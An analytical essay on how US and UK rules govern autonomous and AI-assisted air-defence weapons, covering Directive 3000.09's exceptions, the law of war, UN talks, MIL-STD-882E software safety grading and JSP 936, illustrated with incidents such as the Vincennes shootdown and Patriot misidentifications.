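The Department may also have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine for a report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if that is true of its AI, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and fire at targets, using fixed rules. The official's assurance is also stricter than the directive, so the Department could abandon it without breaking its own policy.

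A memo issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September shortens the approval process for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it gives lawyers 10 days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information. It also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The rules for using the weapons stay the same. Whether skipping the repeat review is safe depends on how narrowly reviewers define "the same use", since a gun that is safe at a desert base may not be safe beside a civil airport.

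### The exception for crewed ships and bases

An autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if its intended use meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning military equipment, and does not target people as such.
- It provides local defence.
- It intercepts an attempted attack that is either time-critical or a saturation attack, one large enough to overwhelm the defences.
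- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship or other platform with people aboard.

The Department of Defense's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel, so the exception allows a crewed jet to be targeted. The weapon doesn't have to be on the ship or base it protects, because the 2023 text covers "networked" defence, which the 2012 version did not mention. A cruiser defending a carrier can therefore qualify, although the Department defines neither "local" nor "time-critical". A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels and vehicles. It doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, even though no lives aboard are at risk.

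The first condition is demanding if read literally. Suppose a supervisor notices only after a launch that the target is an airliner. A typical manual decision takes 15 seconds, during which an interceptor averaging 700 metres per second flies 10.5 kilometres. The missiles hit Flight 655 eight nautical miles from the ship, about 21 seconds away at that speed, so a supervisor who could destroy them in flight would have had about six seconds left. If the airliner had been within 10.5 kilometres, the order would have come too late, and a close-in gun leaves even less time.

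Close-in guns therefore either fail the condition or meet it because the supervisor can stop them before they make another mistake. The second reading is more plausible, since an exception for time-critical attacks would make little sense if it excluded the weapons built for them. But under that reading, a gun could destroy an airliner even if its supervisor did everything the exception requires.

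Exempt weapons still need testing, usable displays, trained operators and a legal review, and they must allow appropriate human judgment. Regional commanders need the senior officials' approval to use them in ways that fall outside the exceptions.

### Three systems under the directive

| System | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid that ranks threats while an officer selects the target | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
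| Aegis ship that launches on doctrine statements without a pause for approval | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required for local defence of crewed ships against sudden or saturation attack |
| New machine-learning system that fires by itself | Autonomous | Not required if it meets the conditions above; otherwise required twice |

A decision aid that only advises is not a weapon, but its ranking function can form part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. Britain's SYCOIEA is not subject to American policy, but under the directive's definitions its classification would depend on one setting. A mode that waits for the officer's acceptance would be semi-autonomous, and one that allows only a veto would be autonomous. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous and needs the senior review unless an exception applies. The directive requires only that the operator keep control over selecting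 the target, so an aid that steers officers through a shortened list, as in St. John's experiment, could still meet this requirement.

The exception covers a ship using Aegis in automatic mode to fire at missiles that are attacking it. It would not cover the same ship, with the same software, firing automatically at every unidentified aircraft that entered a distant zone when no attack was in progress. A commander who wanted to use Aegis that way would first need approval from Washington.

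The exception depends on what a weapon is for, not on how it recognises targets. The Navy could replace a destroyer's written firing rules with a trained classifier and still avoid the senior review, as long as it kept a supervisor at the console. The extra testing duties for AI would apply, but the three officials would not have to examine the results. This is a weakness, because the exception works better for a gun whose firing rules anyone can read than for a classifier whose mistakes engineers can find only by testing. If the Navy put the same classifier on a weapon that searched for missile launchers on land, the weapon would need both approvals.

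Retraining raises the same problem. A weapon that passed the senior review would need another review if its algorithm became substantially different, but for an exempt weapon the directive requires only tests of the change.

### What the law asks of whoever orders fire

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises the main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest treaty statement of these duties is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Britain has joined the Protocol, while the United States has not but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The Protocol defines an attack as violence against an adversary "in offence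 or in defence", so a crew defending its ship has these duties too.

**Distinction** means attacking only military targets. An incoming anti-ship missile is plainly a military target, so the difficulty in air defence is nearly always confirming that a track is a missile or a hostile aircraft.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Shooting down a missile over empty sea easily meets this test, though debris may be a concern near merchant ships or a city. The test does not protect an airliner that the crew has mistaken for a fighter, because the commander does not expect the attack to kill civilians.

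Precautions therefore matter most. The Protocol requires planners of attacks on land to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it requires "all reasonable precautions" in fighting at sea and in the air. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval war, planners should also do everything feasible to limit attacks to military targets.

What is feasible depends on the time and information available. The Vincennes's officers had time to read Flight 655's altitude on a console. Against a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, a crew may be able to check only the track and its IFF reply. But the crew can do much of the checking before an attack, such as finding out whether its own IFF works.

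### How much a crew can decide in advance

Commanders can take many of these precautions by limiting where and when an automatic weapon may fire, and at what targets. Suppose 40 airliners a day pass within range of a ship, and bad data makes one in 10,000 of them appear to meet every condition in a firing rule. If the rule is always active, the expected number of airliners wrongly engaged over 30 days is 0.12. If the crew activates it for only 20 minutes a day, during likely attacks, and flights are spread evenly, the number falls by a factor of 72, to about 0.0017, with no change to the software.

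Geographical limits can help in the same way. A rule that excludes a civil air corridor protects the aircraft in it, but an attacker may also use the corridor, or the ship may move towards it, as the Vincennes did while pursuing the gunboats.

Proportionality is harder to settle beforehand. A commander can choose an area where civilians are unlikely to be, but cannot weigh the lives of people who arrive unexpectedly. The Protocol also requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Rules written in advance cannot fully meet that duty, because someone has to keep watching once the weapon is active. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request human help when it cannot carry out the commander's intentions, but this is useful only if the software can detect the problem. Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado a missile in 2003,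 so it could not have stopped itself on the ground that the jet was friendly.

### Tracing responsibility afterwards

The directive requires appropriate care from anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons, and the White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable. After a wrongful automatic launch, investigators would therefore have to ask who wrote the firing rule, who activated it, who was supervising, who certified the crew's training, and who decided that the weapon needed no senior review.

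Good records let investigators identify exactly who was responsible, but the public may still not find out. The Navy did not publish the Vincennes's doctrine statements or any punishments over the Gettysburg incident.

Identifying who made a mistake doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, although a military can discipline an officer for carelessness and a state may have to pay compensation. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. Critics of autonomous weapons have a fair concern that nobody will be to blame if everyone involved acted reasonably. This can also happen when a person gives the order, as it did with Flight 655, where the Navy's inquiry found nobody negligent. Automatic fire would make this outcome more likely because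 it divides the decision among more people.

### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's policy resembles the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy is more explicit than the American directive about when people can exercise control, but just as vague about how much control is enough. The government's 2025 statement that AI should "support, not replace" human decisions sounds stricter but is no more specific. The Ministry's detailed rules for AI are in JSP 936.

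Neither country has supported a treaty. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 directive with Human Rights Watch, listed both among ten states that had consistently resisted a new binding agreement. The clinic thought the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the review conference of November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. A 2025 draft by the expert group's chair used both "judgement", the term Washington prefers, and "control", the term campaigners want. Under the draft, states would have limited a weapon's targets, area and period of operation, much as a careful Aegis crew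 limits a doctrine statement.

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single country can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure, and that some observers now want states to prepare for talks elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations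 in a UN vote the month before.

None of these accounts mentions a special rule for defensive systems. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that scheme, a predictable gun that fires at missiles would remain legal with limits on its use. A machine-learning system for the same job might be banned if nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. The American exception does not distinguish between these two weapons.

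### Whether a few seconds of supervision count

Campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Governments have never agreed on what makes control meaningful, and air defence is the hardest case because the operator may have only seconds to decide.

Montgomery makes the bluntest argument against compulsory approval, using a fictional destroyer that is lost for lack of it. The earlier timings support her, since a fast missile may leave an officer only seven seconds to decide. Waiting for approval could kill the crew and do little to protect an airliner. The directive similarly calls for an acceptable level of unintended engagements and rejects achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

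Bode and Watts draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of time. They argue that if operators cannot understand or question the system's choice, their presence only makes the weapon appear to be under human control. They also fear that governments will extend this weak standard from air defence to other weapons. The April 2026 targeting doctrine lends some support to this fear because it presents human monitoring as a possible future for military targeting in general. Under Hawley and colleagues' test of conscious problem solving, a supervisor who does nothing while the system fires may not have exercised control at all.

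Both sides are right about the fast missile. Nobody can check it properly in seven seconds, so neither compulsory approval nor supervision would add much. Most of the control has to come from the person who sets the rule and decides when to activate it. Bode and Watts have the better argument about slower tracks, where a person has time to think, which removes the main reason for automatic fire.

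A ship could separate the two cases by how soon a track would reach it. For example, it might fire automatically only at tracks less than 60 seconds away and require approval for everything else. A missile at 900 metres per second would qualify as soon as it came over the horizon, 32 seconds from the ship. Flight 655 would not have qualified when the Vincennes fired, because at its recorded speed it was still about 93 seconds away. In a large raid, the crew might have to raise the limit because there would be too many slower missiles to approve one by one. As on the Vincennes, the extra time would help only if officers used it to check the evidence. The directive does not currently define "time-critical", but a definition could include such a limit.

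## How MIL-STD-882E grades the safety of weapon software

Directive 3000.09 governs when an American weapon may select its own targets, but engineers use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, to decide how thoroughly to check the weapon's software. The standard sets out how a programme finds hazards, reduces them and gets an official to accept any remaining risk. It covers every kind of military system, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. The amount of checking depends partly on how well a person or another safeguard could prevent an accident, so a programme that claims its operators are in control may have less analysis to do.

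### From a hazard to an accepted risk

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, or "mishap". Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the connections between systems and the way people use them. They record each hazard in a tracking system and update the record throughout the equipment's service.

They then rate how bad the accident could be. "Catastrophic" includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million. "Marginal" starts at an injury that causes one lost working day or a loss of $100,000, and "Negligible" covers anything less. No category is higher than Catastrophic, so an accident that kills one sailor gets the same rating as one that kills 290 airline passengers.

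Combining severity with probability gives the risk level:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
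| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a ship with the automatic firing rule from the previous section spends 90 months of its life near civil air traffic. If the rule were always active, the ship would wrongly engage 0.12 airliners a month, or about 11 in total. That is at least Probable, so the risk is High. If the crew activated the rule for only 20 minutes a day, the expected total would be 0.15, which is Remote, so the risk would be Serious.

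The standard has separate probability descriptions for a whole fleet. Even under the restricted rule, 70 such ships would together hit about ten airliners. That matches the fleet description of Occasional, "will occur several times", and makes the risk High again. A programme must record the numerical definitions it uses, but the definitions it chooses can change the result.

Engineers next look for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. The best is a design that removes the hazard. Design changes that make the accident rarer or less severe come second, and devices that interrupt it come third, such as a lock that blocks a launch when the target gives a valid friendly IFF reply. Warnings come fourth, and procedures and training come last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, a programme should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Limiting the firing rule to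 20 minutes a day is a procedure, so it would be a poor way to reduce the risk of hitting an airliner if used by itself.

The programme must check that each measure works, and an official must then accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the more senior programme executive officer, and a High risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the users must formally agree to any Serious or High risk. If experience later shows that a risk is greater than engineers thought, the appropriate official must accept it again.

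### The current edition

The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, is dated 27 September 2023 and listed as the active version. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that Change 1 defines civilian harm and adds its prevention to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. Hales lists no changes to the tables, so the 2012 ratings used here should still apply.

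The change matters for air defence because the standard defines a mishap as causing "unintentional" death. The Vincennes's crew meant to destroy the aircraft, although they did not mean to destroy an airliner. A narrow reading of the definition could exclude such a case. But the 2012 text already instructed engineers to consider effects on the public, and the 2023 wording makes the narrow reading harder to defend. The Pentagon plan behind the change also called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch.

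A larger revision has been slow. A Pentagon working group looked at 31 civilian standards as possible replacements, found one worth evaluating in detail, and rejected it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical team then identified 62 gaps in the present text. If senior officials approved, the Air Force would write an 882F and then plan an 882G. No 882F appears to have come out yet.

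### Why software has no failure rate

The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and adds that historical data cannot supply it. This is because software doesn't wear out and every copy has the same faults, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would a pump's, by running many until they wear out. Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, for example, affected any battery that ran long enough, so the only uncertainty was how long a crew would leave the system running.

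Testing cannot easily fill the gap either. To be 95 per cent confident that software fails less than once in N uses, engineers need about 3N tests without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a million uses, that means about three million tests. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for attacks that have never happened. A change to the software may also make the results out of date.

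Engineers grade software by how directly it controls the hazard and who or what could intervene. They combine this grade with the severity of the possible harm to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. The grade does not measure the chance of failure, so a badly written program gets the same grade as an excellent one that does the same job.

### Five categories of control

The standard calls these grades software control categories:

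| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention to prevent an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete; or supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases, several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
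| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information |

The standard and Directive 3000.09 use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. An operator-supervised gun is autonomous under the directive, but its software could be semi-autonomous under the standard if there is time for a safeguard to stop it. A missile system that waits for an officer's approval is semi-autonomous under the directive and could fall into category 3 under the standard.

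The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

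Each index has a minimum set of tasks, which the standard calls the level of rigour:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety | Medium |
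| 4 | None required | Specific to safety | Low |
| 5 | None required | None required | Not applicable |

The last column shows that a programme can leave the work unfinished if the right official accepts the risk. The service's top acquisition official makes that decision at index 1, but the programme manager can make it at index 3. A more lenient category therefore reduces the required analysis and lowers the rank of the person who can agree to skip it.

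### A threat-ranking aid and an airliner

Suppose a navy develops software that ranks aircraft by threat, much as SYCOIEA does, and one day it puts an airliner at the top of the list. If the crew fires, people die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The category depends on how the crew uses the list:

| Use | Likely category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The list appears beside the normal displays, and the officer has minutes to check it | 4. Influential | 3 |
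| The software proposes an engagement, the officer must approve it, and several independent checks could expose a mistake | 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 |
| The officer must act on the software's output at once, or has a short time to stop it firing | 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| The software fires and nobody has a real chance to stop it | 1. Autonomous | 1 |

The software that ranks the aircraft could be identical in all four cases. Engineers must still analyse its detailed design and code in the third case, but need not analyse either in the first.

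The first classification is open to challenge. Category 4 ("influential") covers software that produces "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only where the worst outcome is Marginal or Negligible. On a literal reading, software that could lead a crew to kill airline passengers can never belong in Category 4. Yet the table gives an index for Category 4 software with a Catastrophic hazard, which implies that some programmes were expected to use that combination. A reviewer could still reasonably reject the Category 4 classification for a threat-ranking aid.

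In the third classification, a note to category 2 assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time an operator needs. The intended meaning is probably the opposite, that the operator has enough time, because software is effectively autonomous when the operator has too little. For a Catastrophic hazard the confusion makes no difference, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1.

Engineers must assess each hazard in every mode of the system, so they can't classify the aid only by the use that gives the officer the most time. An officer might have four minutes to consider a slow aircraft but seven seconds for a fast missile. If the same software handles both, the seven-second case should set the index. A programme could avoid this by making the fast mode a separate function, provided the two are also separate in the code.

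### The officer as a safety measure

The classifications above treat the officer's judgement as something that can stop a software error from becoming an accident. How much protection this gives depends on how often the officer catches the error:

chance of a wrongful engagement = chance of a software error × chance that the officer misses it

Suppose the aid wrongly recommends firing at one airliner in 10,000. If the officer catches 99 of every 100 such errors, one airliner in a million is fired on. If automation bias leads the officer to catch only half, the figure is one in 20,000, or 50 times as many. The software and its category on paper are the same in both cases.

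The experiments on officers and the Patriot inquiries described earlier give reasons to doubt the higher figure. A programme that puts such an aid in category 4 because "the officer decides" is predicting how the officer will behave, and may never have tested that prediction.

Two parts of the standard also conflict to some degree. Its order of preference puts procedures and training last because people do not follow them reliably. An officer's duty to check a recommendation is largely a matter of procedure and training, yet when engineers choose a software category, that duty can help justify less analysis of the code.

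Category 3 is stricter because it requires several independent safeguards. Two displays fed by the same faulty software would count as only one safeguard. For the aid to qualify, engineers would need to trace each source of information to its sensor and show that no single fault could corrupt them all.

The standard requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every risk-reduction measure they choose, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. If the officer's check is one of those measures, the programme should put trained officers in a simulator, insert wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. To support the figure of 99 in 100, it would need about 300 inserted errors with none missed, or more if officers missed a few. This would be expensive, but far more practical than three million software tests. The results would also give the official who accepts the risk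 better evidence than an assurance that a human is in the loop.

### Safety, reliability and effectiveness

A system is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, effective if it defeats the enemy, and safe if it does not cause accidental harm. A missile system with its launchers switched off can be safe and reliable, but it cannot stop an attack. Aegis on the Vincennes was reliable in that it met its specification, but its displays contributed to a fatal mistake by the crew.

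Level-of-rigour tasks mainly provide confidence that software will perform as specified, so they offer less protection when the specification itself is flawed, as with Patriot's overly broad classification criteria in 2003. Analysing the requirements could catch such a flaw, but only if someone asks what else in the sky might meet the criteria.

The failure at Dhahran falls mostly outside MIL-STD-882E, because the standard's definition of a mishap fits an accident better than a failure to stop an enemy missile. The clock error was a reliability failure that made the battery ineffective. A threat-ranking aid can fail in both ways, by putting an airliner at the top of the list or by leaving a missile off it. A safety review that considers only the danger to airliners might recommend a higher alert threshold, which would make missed missiles more likely. The Department of Defense recognises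 this conflict in principle, because it defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost.

### Who checks the work

The programme and its contractors make the first classification, and both have an interest in finishing on time. The Navy's main outside check is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which it created after an accidentally launched rocket started a fire aboard the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, killing 134 people. The board reviews a weapon's hazards during development and before the fleet receives it. A specialist group, the Software System Safety Technical Review Panel, examines the software evidence for the board. This panel is the obvious place to question why a threat-ranking aid is classified as only "influential". The board gives its findings to the programme, but acquisition officials remain responsible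 for accepting the risk.

Weapons shared by several services can go to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, which the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* lists as a reviewer of joint software safety programmes. In August 2026, Army, Navy and Air Force staff gave a half-day session at a safety conference on what developers should expect from the Authorities' technical review panel (Mutuel 2026, in *Developing a Software System for the Department of War*).

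Reviewers and engineers work from two more detailed guides. The American one is the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, first published in 2010. NATO's is AOP-52, first published in 2008, which covers the design and assessment of computing systems related to munitions. MIL-STD-882E refers engineers to both for guidance on carrying out the analyses in its tables. If either conflicts with the standard, the standard takes precedence.

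The Navy separately certifies a ship's combat system before deployment. A safety review focuses on the hazards of a particular weapon or programme, while certification checks whether the versions installed on one ship work together well enough for its mission. IFF, the data links and the missile software can come from different programmes, so certification should be a good chance to find faults in how they interact. The published findings on Gettysburg do not show what the people who certified its combat system knew about its IFF.

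### Accidents that begin in procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that investigators start too late in an accident's history, because many software-related military accidents originate years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software must do. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

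Two older theories dominate the subject. According to "normal accidents" theory, systems with many closely connected parts will eventually fail in unexpected ways. According to "high reliability organisations" theory, experienced people and a strong safety culture can prevent such failures. Ding objects that researchers usually apply both theories to systems already in service and overlook the companies that built them. For example, the official report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

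Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build and test the software in a fixed order. Military users may see a working version only near the end. As a result, he says, displays can be hard to use, developers miss ways in which crews will operate the system, and the faults that testers do find have become too expensive to correct.

His most striking evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis for RCA in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and argued for this so fiercely that he dared his boss to fire him. The display was deployed without that feature. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

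This is one engineer's memory, decades later, of an argument in which events proved him right. Congress's auditors provide firmer support. They interviewed people about Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown, and published their report three weeks after it. They found that crews in sea tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of an attack. Such tests would reveal little about how a crew would interpret an ambiguous aircraft during a gunfight.

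Ding finds a similar pattern in a 2017 collision near Singapore, in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The ship's steering system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and in backup mode it let crew members at different stations take control, so they lost track of who was steering. Operators had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. Crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, so in this case the Navy could have discovered the problem just by asking them.

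For contrast, Ding describes the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which an Air Force software team called Kessel Run had developed through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours, with advice from people in the air operations centre. The airlift eventually took 2,627 flights. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that an error in the planning software would have had different consequences from an error in a weapon. A late flight plan is also much easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch.

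The larger difficulty is that Ding does not compare systems that had famous accidents with those that did not. The waterfall method was normal for American weapons in this period and produced both. His cases therefore show how the method can contribute to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk. He also concedes that early users would not have foreseen everything. Patriot operators who expected to fight ballistic missiles might have approved the same criteria that later matched a Tornado.

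### Whether the standard would have caught these faults

Engineers designed Aegis, the 2003 version of Patriot and the McCain's steering system (whose contract the Navy announced in 2008) before MIL-STD-882E added the current software safety practices in 2012. The question is what those practices would have changed.

They would have had a fair chance of catching the problem with the altitude display. Engineers must now consider human interfaces when they look for hazards, and "operator misreads whether an aircraft is climbing" is an easy one to describe. Once Jaffe had entered it in the tracking system, his boss could not have dismissed it just by arguing with him. Someone would have had to reduce the risk or formally accept it. But this depends on someone like Jaffe recognising the hazard.

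It is less certain that the standard would have exposed the confusion over track numbers, because that confusion arose between two ships. The 2012 edition introduced Task 209, an analysis of hazards in connected systems, which might have exposed it, but a contractor has to perform the task only if the contract requires it. A programme must carry out the basic hazard process either way, but engineers who look at one ship at a time could miss what happens when another ship changes a track number.

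Ding cites Paul Scharre's account that operational tests had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The present standard would have required an official to accept that risk by name. Because the hazard was Catastrophic and testers had seen it, its risk level should have been Serious or High, so a users' representative would also have had to agree. These requirements make a fault harder to ignore, but an official under pressure to field the system can still accept the risk.

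Having a users' representative only partly addresses Ding's complaint. The standard requires this person to be equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk. For a High risk, that means someone very senior, who is unlikely to have used the console recently and who formally agrees after engineers have done most of their work. Ding wants the people who will use the system to try early versions while the design can still change. The standard allows this, and its instruction to consider users' skills and abilities encourages it, but the mandatory sections don't require any sailor to try a prototype.

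The Gettysburg case is the most direct test of the standard, because the standard had been in force for 12 years by then. The ship's Aegis software still had faults serious enough for the Navy to spend tens of millions of dollars on repairs. Some of that code may be much older than the standard, under which engineers "should" reconsider the category of old software when they connect it to other systems. The Navy hasn't published the ship's safety records, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers missed the IFF hazard, underrated it or accepted it. If they accepted it, the standard required "effective communications" between the programme office and the users about new and changed hazards, but the watch crew that night did not know its IFF was failing.

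Frequent releases give crews more and earlier chances to report problems, but they also make the safety work harder, because engineers have to decide each time how much of the analysis to repeat. At index 1, the analysis includes the code. The Navy's new combat software is due for an update every six months, and a programme that finds the repeated analysis burdensome can reduce it by arguing that the officer, not the software, makes the decision.

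## Britain's JSP 936 and the testing of machine learning

American engineers grade weapon software by how directly it controls a hazard, and each grade requires a fixed minimum of analysis and testing. Britain instead requires suppliers to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe for its intended use. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added rules for AI, published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* and known as JSP 936. The rules cover decision aids as well as weapons, so they would now apply to systems such as STARTLE and SYCOIEA, which the Royal Navy tested at sea in 2021.

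The Ministry defines AI broadly, as machines doing work that would usually take human intelligence, particularly if they learn it from data. Its examples include expert systems, which follow human-written rules. Software that ranks threats by fixed rules could therefore count as AI, although the most demanding requirements concern software that learns.

### Who is accountable

Each of the Ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects follow the rules. All had done so by the Ministry's 2025 progress report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants. When software passes from developers to its users,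 the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

JSP 936 states that the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". Projects must also name the people responsible for other things that affect the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. They must record the hazards the AI introduces, the source of its data, the model's known errors, and the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The Ministry calls these conditions the operational design domain. Riskier projects should also record why AI is a better choice than existing technology.

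The level of approval depends on a risk rating that combines impact and likelihood:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that acts for the whole Ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or Minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

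The rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If a project lists the officer's check as a safeguard, the rating assumes that the officer catches the software's errors. A more junior body could then approve the project because of a check whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

The Ministry has adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" without defining how much control is meaningful, but the practical duties are clearer. For every agreed use, a project must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable, and it must analyse how people and software divide the work in every mode. SYCOIEA would need one analysis for the mode in which the operator accepts a recommendation and another for any mode in which the operator can only veto. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that an expert check the AI's output when it supports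 a risky decision. With seven seconds to act, the officer already at the console would be the only expert available to do this.

The Ministry calls much of JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Part 2, which contains the method for rating risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool made with the Ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders therefore could not check why a project was rated Moderate rather than Major. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and describes practical difficulties in applying them.

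### The safety case

JSP 936 supplements older safety rules. The main one is Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which binds contractors. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Contractors must use several kinds of evidence, so that an error in one does not undermine the whole argument. Their engineering work must also be able to find evidence that the system is unsafe, which people trying to prove it safe can easily overlook.

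The Ministry must reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". It can stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that over its service life a ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard. The expected loss is 0.2 lives. A second identification check that halved the risk would save an expected 0.1 lives, worth £200,000 if the Ministry valued preventing one death at £2 million. The Ministry could not refuse the check because it cost £300,000, but it probably could if the check cost £10 million. If the risk were intolerable without the check, the Ministry would have to reduce it whatever the cost.

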